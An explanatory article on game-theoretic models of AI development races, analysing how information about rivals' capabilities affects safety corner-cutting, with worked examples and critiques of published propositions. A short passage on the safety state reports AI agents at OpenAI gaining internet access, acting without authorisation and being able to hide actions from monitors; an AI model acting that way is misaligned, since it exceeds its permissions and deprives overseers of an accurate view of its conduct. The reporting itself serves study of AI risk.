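# Imperfect information in models of AI development races

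## What competitors in an AI race cannot see

AI race models apply game theory, the study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, to developers or states competing to build a powerful AI system first. Economists and political scientists use these models mainly to work out how much safety each competitor will give up to get ahead. They rely on theory partly because they have little other evidence. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) justified their model by the lack of easy access to data on the race.

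A developer cannot see inside a rival's laboratory and may only partly understand its own systems. Similarly, the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War without knowing how far Germany had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

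### What a race model contains

The players are developers, or the states behind them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams, while Emery-Xu and colleagues use two states. Each player has a capability, meaning how advanced its AI research or systems are. Both models are static, so each player's capability is set before the race starts, and all players choose once, at the same time.

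Most models assume a very large prize for finishing first. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in a paper on the US and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes furthest, treating the race as close to winner-takes-all.

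The safety-performance trade-off arises because precautions and approvals take time, which a less scrupulous rival can use to get ahead. Han and colleagues model the trade-off as a difference in pace. A race takes a certain number of steps. A developer that follows safety procedures pays for them and moves at speed 1, while one that ignores them moves faster. The static models instead define performance in the race as capability minus safety, so a developer with capability 1.2 competes at 0.3 if its safety level is 0.9 and at 0.7 if it lowers that level to 0.5. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes the same pressure from inside the industry and warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

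The last element is a disaster that harms everyone, including competitors that took every precaution. In the basic version of Han and colleagues' model, however, the setback falls only on the developer that cut corners, and they treat wider harm as an extension. In the static models, disaster can happen only after someone has won and put the system to use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) follows two firms over time. Each firm picks a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Disaster can happen during development, whenever the leading firm is ahead of progress in safety. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, never falls as the leader gets further ahead of safety.

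### What each side stands to gain

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the stakes of the static race into one formula. Player i, racing against player j, has the expected payoff

E[uᵢ] = sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins)

Here s is a player's safety level, the probability that its system works without disaster if that player wins and deploys it. A player gets 1 from winning safely and 0 from a disaster. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. At η = 0, a player does not mind who wins so long as the system is safe. At η = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and the second half of the formula is zero. Enmity can be high because the two sides are old enemies, or because the technology would give its owner such a large advantage that losing is dangerous.

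Suppose a developer has a safety level of 0.8 and a 60 per cent chance of winning, its rival has a safety level of 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. The developer's payoff is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66. The chance of disaster is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 per cent. If the developer cuts its safety level, it wins more often, but each win is worth less. The increase in its chance of winning depends on decisiveness (m), which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises that chance.

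Other models use this structure with different symbols. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a safe win also has a payoff of 1, and a safe loss has a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

### Five things that may be hidden

To use the formula, a player needs some idea of its own chance of winning and of its rival's safety level. Both depend on facts that the player may not be able to observe, and five of these facts are easy to confuse with one another.

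A developer can count its chips and researchers but still may not know **its own capability**. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI groups have a fair idea of their resources but do not know how hard AI is or which routes lead to it, so in effect they are ignorant of how capable they are. This point was probably stronger then than it is now. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard complete ignorance as a lower bound, because real states usually have some understanding of how to build the technology they want.

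**The rival's capability** is what people usually have in mind when they talk about secrecy. Outsiders have only rough estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. The article also gives a possible gap of up to nine months after tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a persistent American worry that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) miss.

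**The rival's current pace** is separate from its position, because a developer can be far ahead but making no progress. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on the announcement would have believed for three weeks that the pause was still on. Such delays matter when one side will hold back only if the other does. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every other competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In one version of its model, a firm learns of its rival's stop only after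 a random delay, called the monitoring lag.

A leader may know the size of today's gap without knowing how fast the laggard would move if the leader slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that a country considering a slowdown should care about the gap that would exist after it slowed. That gap could differ a good deal from today's because part of Chinese progress comes from following American work. ChinaTalk estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the US so closely.

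**The safety state** of a system is whether it does what its developers intend. The safety level in the formula is instead a probability, which a developer can raise through effort. A careful developer can still end up with a system that misbehaves, and may find out late. After an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, also found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. If OpenAI needed a review to learn this much about its own agents, its competitors had even less information.

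Finally, a competitor may not know **what its rival would do with a win**. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States that gains an overwhelming advantage from AI and might, or might not, use it to threaten the survival of other states. Public statements are some evidence of a rival's intentions. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises an essay in which Amodei demands that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But Amodei does not control the American government, and a foreign reader may doubt how much his view counts. Patell and Guest add that a state's good intentions may change when its officials are replaced or once it holds overwhelming power.

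### Beliefs, signals and equilibrium

Private information is a fact that one side knows and its rival does not. Common knowledge is the other extreme, a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. These further levels matter in practice, because two developers may each notice that the other has paused and still not trust the situation if neither is sure its own pause has been noticed.

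Most evidence about a rival is a noisy signal, meaning that it is correct more often than it is misleading. A good benchmark score suggests a capable developer, but a weaker developer that prepared for that benchmark may also get one. A sensible competitor adjusts its beliefs in response to such evidence, using Bayes' rule to calculate how much.

An example with invented numbers shows how these ideas fit together. Developer A's capability is common knowledge. Developer B is either close to A or far behind, and only B knows which. Game theorists call these two possible versions of B its types. Each developer chooses between full safety (s = 1) and cutting corners (s = 0.8). Enmity is 1, so a developer's payoff is its own safety level times its chance of winning.

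If B is close, each has an even chance of winning when both make the same choice, but if only one cuts corners, that one wins nine times in ten. If B is far behind, A wins nine times in ten whatever either does.

B's choice is easy to work out because B knows its own type. Against a careful A, a close B gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 by cutting corners and 0.50 by being careful. Against an A that cuts corners it gets 0.40 by doing the same and 0.10 by being careful. So a close B cuts corners in either case. A distant B wins one time in ten regardless, and cutting corners would only reduce its payoff from 0.10 to 0.08, so it stays careful. A can follow this reasoning without knowing which B it faces, and its own payoffs are then these:

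| | B is close (and cuts corners) | B is far behind (and stays careful) |
|---|---|---|
| A stays careful | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| A cuts corners | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

A's choice now depends on p, the probability that A gives to B being close. Being careful is worth 0.10p + 0.90(1 − p) to A, and cutting corners is worth 0.40p + 0.72(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 3/8. If A puts the probability at one in four, being careful is worth 0.70 and cutting corners 0.64, so A stays careful. The result is a Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does its best given its beliefs about what it cannot see. In this equilibrium A is careful, and B cuts corners if it is close but not if it is distant. The equilibrium has to include a plan for both types of B, even though only one of them exists, because A does not know which one it faces.

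Now B releases a model. Suppose a close B would produce an impressive release three times in four, and a distant B one time in four. The release is impressive. Before it, the chance that B was close and would release an impressive model was 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The chance that B was distant and would release an impressive model was 3/4 × 1/4, also 3/16. These are equal, so A's belief that B is close rises from one in four to one in two. That is above 3/8, so A now cuts corners. After a disappointing release, A's belief would have fallen to one in ten, and A would have stayed careful.

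In the example the release simply happens, but in reality B might choose what to publish, and A would have to consider why. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium covers such cases. It also requires each side to update its beliefs from what it observes, consistently with the other side's strategy.

### The three information conditions

In the static models, each player draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and some maximum μ, rather than being one of two types. Every value is equally likely, and the range is common knowledge. In the original version of the model, Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions that differ only in who sees the draws, and Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the same three.

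| Condition | What a player knows | What its safety level can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nobody's capability, not even its own | Only the general terms of the race |
| Private information | Its own capability | Its own capability |
| Public information | Every player's capability | The capability gap |

Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of private information is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities that most maps left out. Information can be public because a state wants to show its strength, as with the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, or because spying has become so good that nobody can keep a secret.

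These conditions vary what a player knows about only two of the five hidden facts, its own capability and its rival's. Enmity is common knowledge throughout, so every player knows how bad losing would be. Nobody learns the safety state before the winner uses its system. Pace is not part of Armstrong and colleagues' model because each player moves only once. Fudenberg and Koh note that the question of who can observe what during the race therefore does not arise.

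### Whether a clearer view helps

In the example of A and B, an impressive release led a careful developer to cut corners. With a different starting belief, a release can have the opposite effect. If A starts out thinking there is an even chance that B is close, it cuts corners before seeing any evidence. A disappointing release then lowers its estimate to one in four, and A becomes careful.

Researchers disagree about which of these effects matters more in a real race. Armstrong and colleagues regard knowledge of capabilities as an information hazard, meaning that learning the truth raises the risk of disaster, because competitors that can see they are level have a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues put more weight on competitors that discover a wide gap and so have less to gain from racing. Fudenberg and Koh focus on whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped,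 and someone could consistently want that to be visible while wanting capabilities to stay secret. Whether seeing a rival more clearly lowers or raises the danger may depend on which fact about the rival is revealed.

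## The case that knowing a rival's capability raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues based their warning about information on the three conditions described above. They released their model as a technical report in 2013 and published it in *AI and Society* in 2016. With two teams, each condition's solution is short enough to derive in full.

A team's score is its capability x, which lies between 0 and μ, minus its safety level s. The team with the higher score wins, however small the difference, and the loser gets 1 − η if the winner's system is safe.

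The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

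### How careful each team is

In every condition, a team weighs the extra races it would win by cutting safety by a small amount ε against the higher chance that each win ends in disaster. When both teams have safety level s, winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − η)s = ηs.

Suppose first that nobody knows any capability, not even their own. The teams are in identical positions, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by ε also wins the races it would have lost by less than ε, and the chance of such a race is about ε/μ. Its gain is therefore ηs × ε/μ. Its cost is ε/2, because in the half of races it would have won anyway, its system is now ε more likely to fail. Gain and cost are equal when

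s = μ/(2η)

If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses 1, and the same cap applies to the other two results.

With private information, a team that knows its own capability x picks a level s(x) to suit it. More capable teams still end up with higher scores, so a team at x wins whenever its rival is weaker, which has probability x/μ. A cut of ε therefore costs it ε × x/μ. The gain depends on how closely the scores bunch together. If safety rises by s′ for each extra unit of capability, scores rise by only 1 − s′, and a cut of ε overtakes any rival up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. The rival is in that band with probability ε/((1 − s′)μ). Setting gain equal to cost gives ηs/(1 − s′) = x. A straight line s = kx satisfies this if ηk = 1 − k, so

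s(x) = x/(η + 1)

A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by being careless. The team just above it in capability then has to cut some safety to stay ahead, and so does each stronger team in turn, though the pressure weakens as capability rises.

With public information, both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard leaves the leader alone as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − η)s, which means that s is no more than Δ/η. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without inviting a challenge, and it chooses

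s = Δ/η

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the laggard's level of safety, as a limiting case of their model. It is 1 − η times the leader's, where η is enmity, so at full enmity (η = 1) the laggard takes no precautions. When the capability gap is smaller than η, this difference in safety makes the laggard's score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose the race if it became any more careful.

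### A worked example

If μ = 2 and η = 1, capabilities run from 0 to 2 and a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

With no information, s = 2/(2 × 1) = 1. Both teams are fully safe, and the risk of disaster is 0.

With private information, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2 averages 4/3. The winner's safety level therefore averages 2/3, and the risk is 1/3.

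With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap until the gap reaches 1, and it is fully safe beyond that. Small gaps are more common than large ones. The probability density of a gap of size Δ is (2 − Δ)/2, which falls steadily from 1 at a dead heat to 0 at the largest possible gap. The risk is the leader's chance of disaster, 1 − Δ, averaged over the gaps below 1:

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = ½ × (2 − 3/2 + 1/3) = 5/12

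So the danger in this race rises with each addition to what the teams know, from 0 to 33 per cent and then to 42 per cent.

The second step disappears if μ = 1. With no information, s and the risk are both 1/2. With private information, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap between the teams' capabilities, which averages 1/3 for two random draws, so the risk is again 2/3. At full enmity, for every μ up to 1, learning a rival's capability doesn't change the overall risk once each team knows its own.

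The paper's general formulas give the risk for other values:

| μ | η | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the fourth row, public information is clearly safer than private. The paper's abstract says that danger rises the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but its results don't fully support that claim. Complete ignorance is safest in every case, but no real developer is completely ignorant. For developers that know roughly how capable they are, the paper's case against learning about rivals holds only if enmity is high or capability matters a good deal more than recklessness.

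### Why a visible near-tie is dangerous

Specific draws from the example with μ = 2 and η = 1 show where the extra risk comes from. Suppose A has a capability of 1.8 and B has 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.9 and B chooses 0.85. A wins, and the risk is 10 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, A cannot keep its safety at 0.9. Its score would also be 0.9, and B could beat that by lowering its own safety to 0.79. A would then have to cut its safety too, and B would cut again. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through small steps like these. The cuts stop when A's safety reaches 0.1, because B could then match A's score only with a system that is certain to fail. The risk is now 90 per cent, even though both teams are very capable and could have been careful.

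A wide gap has the opposite effect. If A has a capability of 1.6 and B has 0.4, A's safety is 0.8 under private information, because A doesn't know whether B is close behind. Under public information, A sees that B is no threat and chooses full safety, so the risk falls from 20 per cent to 0.

Which effect is larger overall depends on how often each situation occurs. Under private information, risk is high only if the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Under public information, the teams only need to be close in capability, however capable they are. As μ grows, the probability that both teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μ², while the probability of a close race shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. At μ = 10 and η = 1, teams with private information cut corners only if their capability is below 2, and both fall below 2 in 4 per cent of races. With public information,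 the gap is small enough to make the leader cut corners in 19 per cent of races.

This is the information hazard that Armstrong and colleagues warn of, and it arises even though nobody misreads the evidence or steals a design. They would encourage teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep what they know secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

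### More teams and more enmity

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ = 2 and η = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent with no information, from 33 to 67 per cent with private information, and from 42 to 67 per cent with public information. The exception is private information when μ is high. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to about 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues prefer mergers and do not recommend breaking up AI projects on this basis, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another's capabilities.

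Lower enmity reduces the risk in every condition that carries any risk. At μ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk under public information from 42 to 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and agreed aims as ways to lower enmity.

Bova and colleagues add another method to the model, a windfall clause, under which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's gains go to causes the loser also cares about. If firms pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, enmity would be halved. Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would regret signing once they learned each other's capabilities, and find that they rarely would. This is useful if capabilities are likely to become public anyway, because firms that signed early could still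 be willing to keep the agreement afterwards.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the model, discussed the question without mathematics in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). His judgement there is more guarded than the model's abstract, and he calls the effect of openness about capability mixed. He uses the phrase to mean letting outsiders know what AI can do at a given time and how soon to expect further advances. Such openness would help governments and the public prepare, and it could direct money to safety research when the need was greatest. It would also show a government when to take over a leading project, which may or may not be welcome.

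Against this, Bostrom sets the risk of a fiercer race, citing the model. He notes that transparency about capabilities would be expected to intensify the race even if it revealed nothing that helped anyone design an AI. A developer could therefore make the race more dangerous by announcing how well its system performed, even without publishing code or methods. But Bostrom attributes the result to "one simple model", and he leans towards thinking that wider foresight would do more good than harm politically.

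Bostrom worries more firmly about publishing algorithms and source code, but for a different reason: it narrows the gap between developers by letting weaker ones catch up. He imagines a leader that needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if several rivals are just behind, doing so may mean giving up first place to someone less careful.

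Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that complete openness about research would slow the race instead. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each would also bear all the danger that its own research added, because its discoveries would advance its rivals' systems along with its own. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to complete the last stretch of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months under either a common rule or perfect openness.

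The two arguments are compatible, because being slightly ahead still earns a prize in Bostrom's close race but not in Gan's ideal case. Actual releases are closer to what Bostrom describes because, as Gan acknowledges, they come late and laboratories keep some research to themselves.

### What the model leaves out

In the abstract of the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues added that the model can serve as a guide to safer development only if its results hold in more realistic models. Three of the model's simplifications matter most for its results about information.

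In the model, teams choose their safety level once. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that a laboratory may invest much more in safety once its leaders believe their work is dangerous. Learning about its own progress could then make a developer more careful, which never happens in the model. The commenter thinks this weakens the claim about knowing a team's own capability but not the claim about knowing its rivals'. That seems right, since a leading team alarmed by its own work still has to worry about a competitor close behind.

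Armstrong and colleagues expect a race that unfolds over time to be more dangerous, because one small safety cut would lead to another, as happens when developers know they are nearly tied. They did not model this, however, and a longer race also lets developers respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms watch each other's progress, allows for such responses.

In the model, teams also know a capability either exactly or not at all, although the 2013 report acknowledges in a footnote that the information could be fuzzy. Real estimates of a rival's capability fall in between. The result for public capabilities depends on precise knowledge, because the leader sets its safety at exactly the level that stops the laggard from challenging. A leader that thinks the gap is between 0.1 and 0.7 cannot do that, and none of the three solutions shows whether it would be more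 or less careful.

One developer may also learn a rival's capability by spying. A short calculation with the same assumptions (μ = 2, η = 1) suggests that this, unlike making capabilities public, leaves the average risk of disaster unchanged. Suppose A secretly learns B's capability, while B goes on behaving as if all information were private. If A's capability is 1.8 and B's is 1.7, B's score is 0.85, and A can raise its safety from 0.9 to almost 0.95 and still win. This cuts the disaster risk from 10 to about 5 per cent. If the capabilities are reversed, A can win a race it would otherwise have lost by lowering its safety from 0.85 to just under 0.8, which raises the risk from 10 to about 20 per cent. Over all possible draws these effects cancel out, and the risk stays at 1/3. It rises to 5/12 only when B also knows the gap and both sides act on it.

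The last assumption is that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* likewise treats a race with a predetermined winner as an extreme case, in which there is no doubt about how much capability the goal requires. The assumption strongly affects the public near-tie, where B can turn a sure loss into a sure win with a tiny cut in safety, and A has to give up nearly all its own safety to prevent it. If luck decided part of the outcome, the same cut would only slightly improve B's odds, and A would have much less reason to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that enough luck can make public information safer than private information even when enmity is high.

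## The case that openness about capability usually helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the better performer always wins, which is why a visible near-tie is so dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the model's payoffs and three information conditions but let the weaker performer win some of the time. They conclude that revealing capabilities lowers the risk of disaster, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees a win. Part of that conclusion relies on a formula that appears to be wrong.

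### Adding luck to the race

A player's score k is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now only makes winning more likely:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

This is a logistic function of the gap between the scores, and m is decisiveness. A player that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and almost always at m = 50. At m = 0 both players are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

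The physicist Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. In a summary of their paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that Soviet scientists, who were behind, had already discovered that graphite could do this but failed to apply it. A model in which the stronger side always wins cannot account for such accidents.

### What each side does

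Proposition 1 covers players who know nobody's capability, including their own. Both choose

s = μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])

where F(c) is the probability that a player's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. Without luck the square bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier μ/(2η). Luck makes the bracket smaller, so both players are more careful.

With private information, according to Proposition 2, a player of capability x chooses

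s(x) = ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η

with the integral running from −∞ to x. Safety rises with capability, and more capable players still have higher scores.

Proposition 3 says that the public condition has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. It has no simple formula, but the reasoning behind it is short. If player i cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × m × P(i wins) × P(j wins), and each extra win is worth sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ. The cost is ε × P(i wins), because its system is now more likely to fail whenever it wins. Gain and cost balance when

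sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ = 1 / (m × P(j wins))

When two rivals can see that they are equally capable, each wins half the time, so both choose a safety level of s = 2/(ηm). At η = 0.9, that level is only 0.04 if m = 50, but 0.37 if m = 6 and 0.56 if m = 4. Below about m = 2.2, they take no risks.

The near-tie from the previous section, with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 and full enmity, carried a 90 per cent risk when both sides could see it. At m = 4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.54 and the laggard 0.47, and the risk falls to about 50 per cent. However, luck raises the risk when the gap is wide. With capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4, the leader is still fully safe, but the laggard now wins about one race in eight with a safety level of 0.29, so the risk rises from 0 to about 9 per cent.

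Emery-Xu and colleagues think this explains why leading AI labs published capabilities results while also investing in safety, which the older model would not predict. But this behavior fits a race with low enmity just as well as it fits one with a lot of luck.

### Learning that the gap is small or large

According to Proposition 4, races that are more decisive (higher m) are more dangerous. In the no-information and private conditions, the risk always rises with m, except where the risk is zero. For the public condition, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher in the limit of large m than in the limit of small m. In their simulations of that condition, the risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

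According to Proposition 5, complete ignorance is always safer than private information, while the ranking of private and public information depends on m. As in the race without luck, disclosure leads close rivals to cut their safety but distant ones to compete less. The argument for openness is that luck weakens the first effect faster than the second.

The second effect, often described as discouragement, is that a laggard stops taking risks when it sees it cannot win. The model produces this only if the laggard can tolerate losing. At η = 0.5 and m = 10, the laggard's safety level rises from 0.40 when the race is even to about 0.60 when it is far behind. When enmity is high, at η = 0.9 and m = 4, the laggard's safety level falls from 0.56 to 0.36 at the widest gap the paper's example allows. The overall risk still drops, from 44 per cent to under 3 per cent, because the leader becomes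 fully safe and the laggard hardly ever wins.

A race that unfolds over time can discourage laggards more directly. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, cites a model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir in which players who are behind without knowing it work harder than those who know they are behind. The laboratory evidence is less encouraging, judging by the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

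### The computed case

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate Proposition 5 with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. On their graph, private information is the riskiest condition when m is below 6, and public information is the riskiest when m is above 6. Emery and colleagues give some of the underlying values, including a risk at m = 4 of 36 per cent with private information and 31 per cent with public information. At m = 7, the figures are 45 and 47 per cent.

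Recalculating from the condition for sᵢ above reproduces the public figures but not the private ones. Something is wrong with Proposition 2, because the three information conditions should agree when μ is almost zero. Everyone then has nearly the same capability and knows it, so all three describe the same race. Propositions 1 and 3 both give 2/(ηm), but at η = 1 Proposition 2 gives 2 ln 2/m, which is 31 per cent lower.

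The cause seems to be the draft's proof, which lets a rival's safety level depend on its luck as well as its capability, even though a player has to choose its safety level before it knows how lucky it will be. This mistake bunches the scores together, so a small safety cut appears to win more races than it really would. Without luck the problem disappears, so the formula still gives the right answer in that limit.

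A player with private information should instead average over all the rivals it might face. If W(k) is its chance of winning with score k, and W′(k) is how fast that chance rises with k, its best safety level is

s = W(k)/W′(k) + (1 − η)s̄

Here s̄ is the average safety level of its possible rivals, with the most weight on those with similar scores. The fourth column below comes from an approximate numerical solution for the same case.

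| m | No information | Private, by Proposition 2 | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| Limit (no luck) | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

On these figures, the switch at m = 6 disappears. Public information is riskier than private information at both finite values, and the two are equally risky only when luck has no effect.

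Luck can still make secrecy safer when enmity is lower. At μ = 1 and η = 0.5, the risk in the race without luck is 42 per cent with public information and 56 per cent with private. With luck at m = 10, the same method gives roughly 36 per cent for public information and 31 per cent for private. Two examples don't settle the question for every μ and η, but they remove the main numerical support for the claim that openness is safer in less decisive races.

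A smaller slip affects the paper's inequality (2), which states when public information is riskier than private in a race without luck. The article prints the condition as μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η). For μ of at least η + 1, the two risks are

public: η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

private: (η + 1)²/(3μ²)

Public information is riskier than private information when μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η). The printed formula has (η + 1)³ where it should have (η + 1)², and it fails on a case worked out earlier. At μ = 2 and η = 1, the risk is 42 per cent with public information and 33 per cent with private. This fits the correct threshold of 5/3, but the printed formula gives a threshold of 3, which would make private information riskier.

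When μ is below η + 1, even the most capable player with private information chooses less than full safety, and a different formula applies. Under that formula, the two risks cross at almost exactly μ = 1.44 when η = 0.9. The computed case uses this value of μ, so the last row of the table is a tie.

### Why knowing one's own capability doesn't help

The table's no-information column supports the other half of Proposition 5. In this case, players who know nothing are fully safe until m reaches about 4.8, and their risk never exceeds 20 per cent.

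A player that doesn't know its own capability must assume it will win half the time, so cutting corners would spoil many wins it would have had anyway. Its rival reasons the same way. Once players learn their own capabilities, weak ones become careless and stronger ones give up some safety to stay ahead, as they do in the race without luck. A very capable player may become more careful, but it cannot go beyond full safety, and in the paper's model these gains never outweigh the losses.

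Nobody could turn this into a policy, but it suggests that an internal breakthrough can make a race more dangerous before any rival hears of it.

### When the loser's system can also cause a disaster

In the model so far, only the winner's system can fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both sides run risky tests along the way, such as the US satellite launch that failed in December 1957. They replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average, γ times the winner's level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, where γ lies between 0.5 and 1.

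In the no-information condition, this multiplies the safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η) before the cap at 1 is applied. If the two sides count equally (γ = 0.5) and η = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55. In the computed case at m = 4, players who were fully safe now choose a safety level of about 0.58, and the risk rises from 0 to 42 per cent.

Safety has become a public good. A player's precautions still slow only that player, but a careless rival can now undo part of the benefit. Pollution that crosses borders creates the same problem.

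The paper finds an effect in the same direction in all three conditions, using simulations for the public one. A weak player's choices now matter even if it loses, so it has a reason to be careful when enmity is below 1. Moderately capable players, who win more often than weak ones, then become the most reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers in such a race should worry more about high-capability developers and could, for instance, share safety knowledge with the leader.

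This extension probably suits AI better than the basic model does. A laboratory in second place still trains and releases powerful systems.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader and by whether capabilities were public. The entries give the risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the race for intercontinental missiles |
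| Public information | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the late 1950s, the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in the missile race, and the United States responded by rapidly building up its own force. In fact, by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a small lead. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but after Sputnik he pushed the delayed American programme forward, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later.

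South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without announcing them, and no rival hurried to match it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries can see how far behind the nuclear powers they are. Technically able states such as Argentina and Brazil have stayed out of the race, though a few states with enough enmity, such as North Korea, have joined it.

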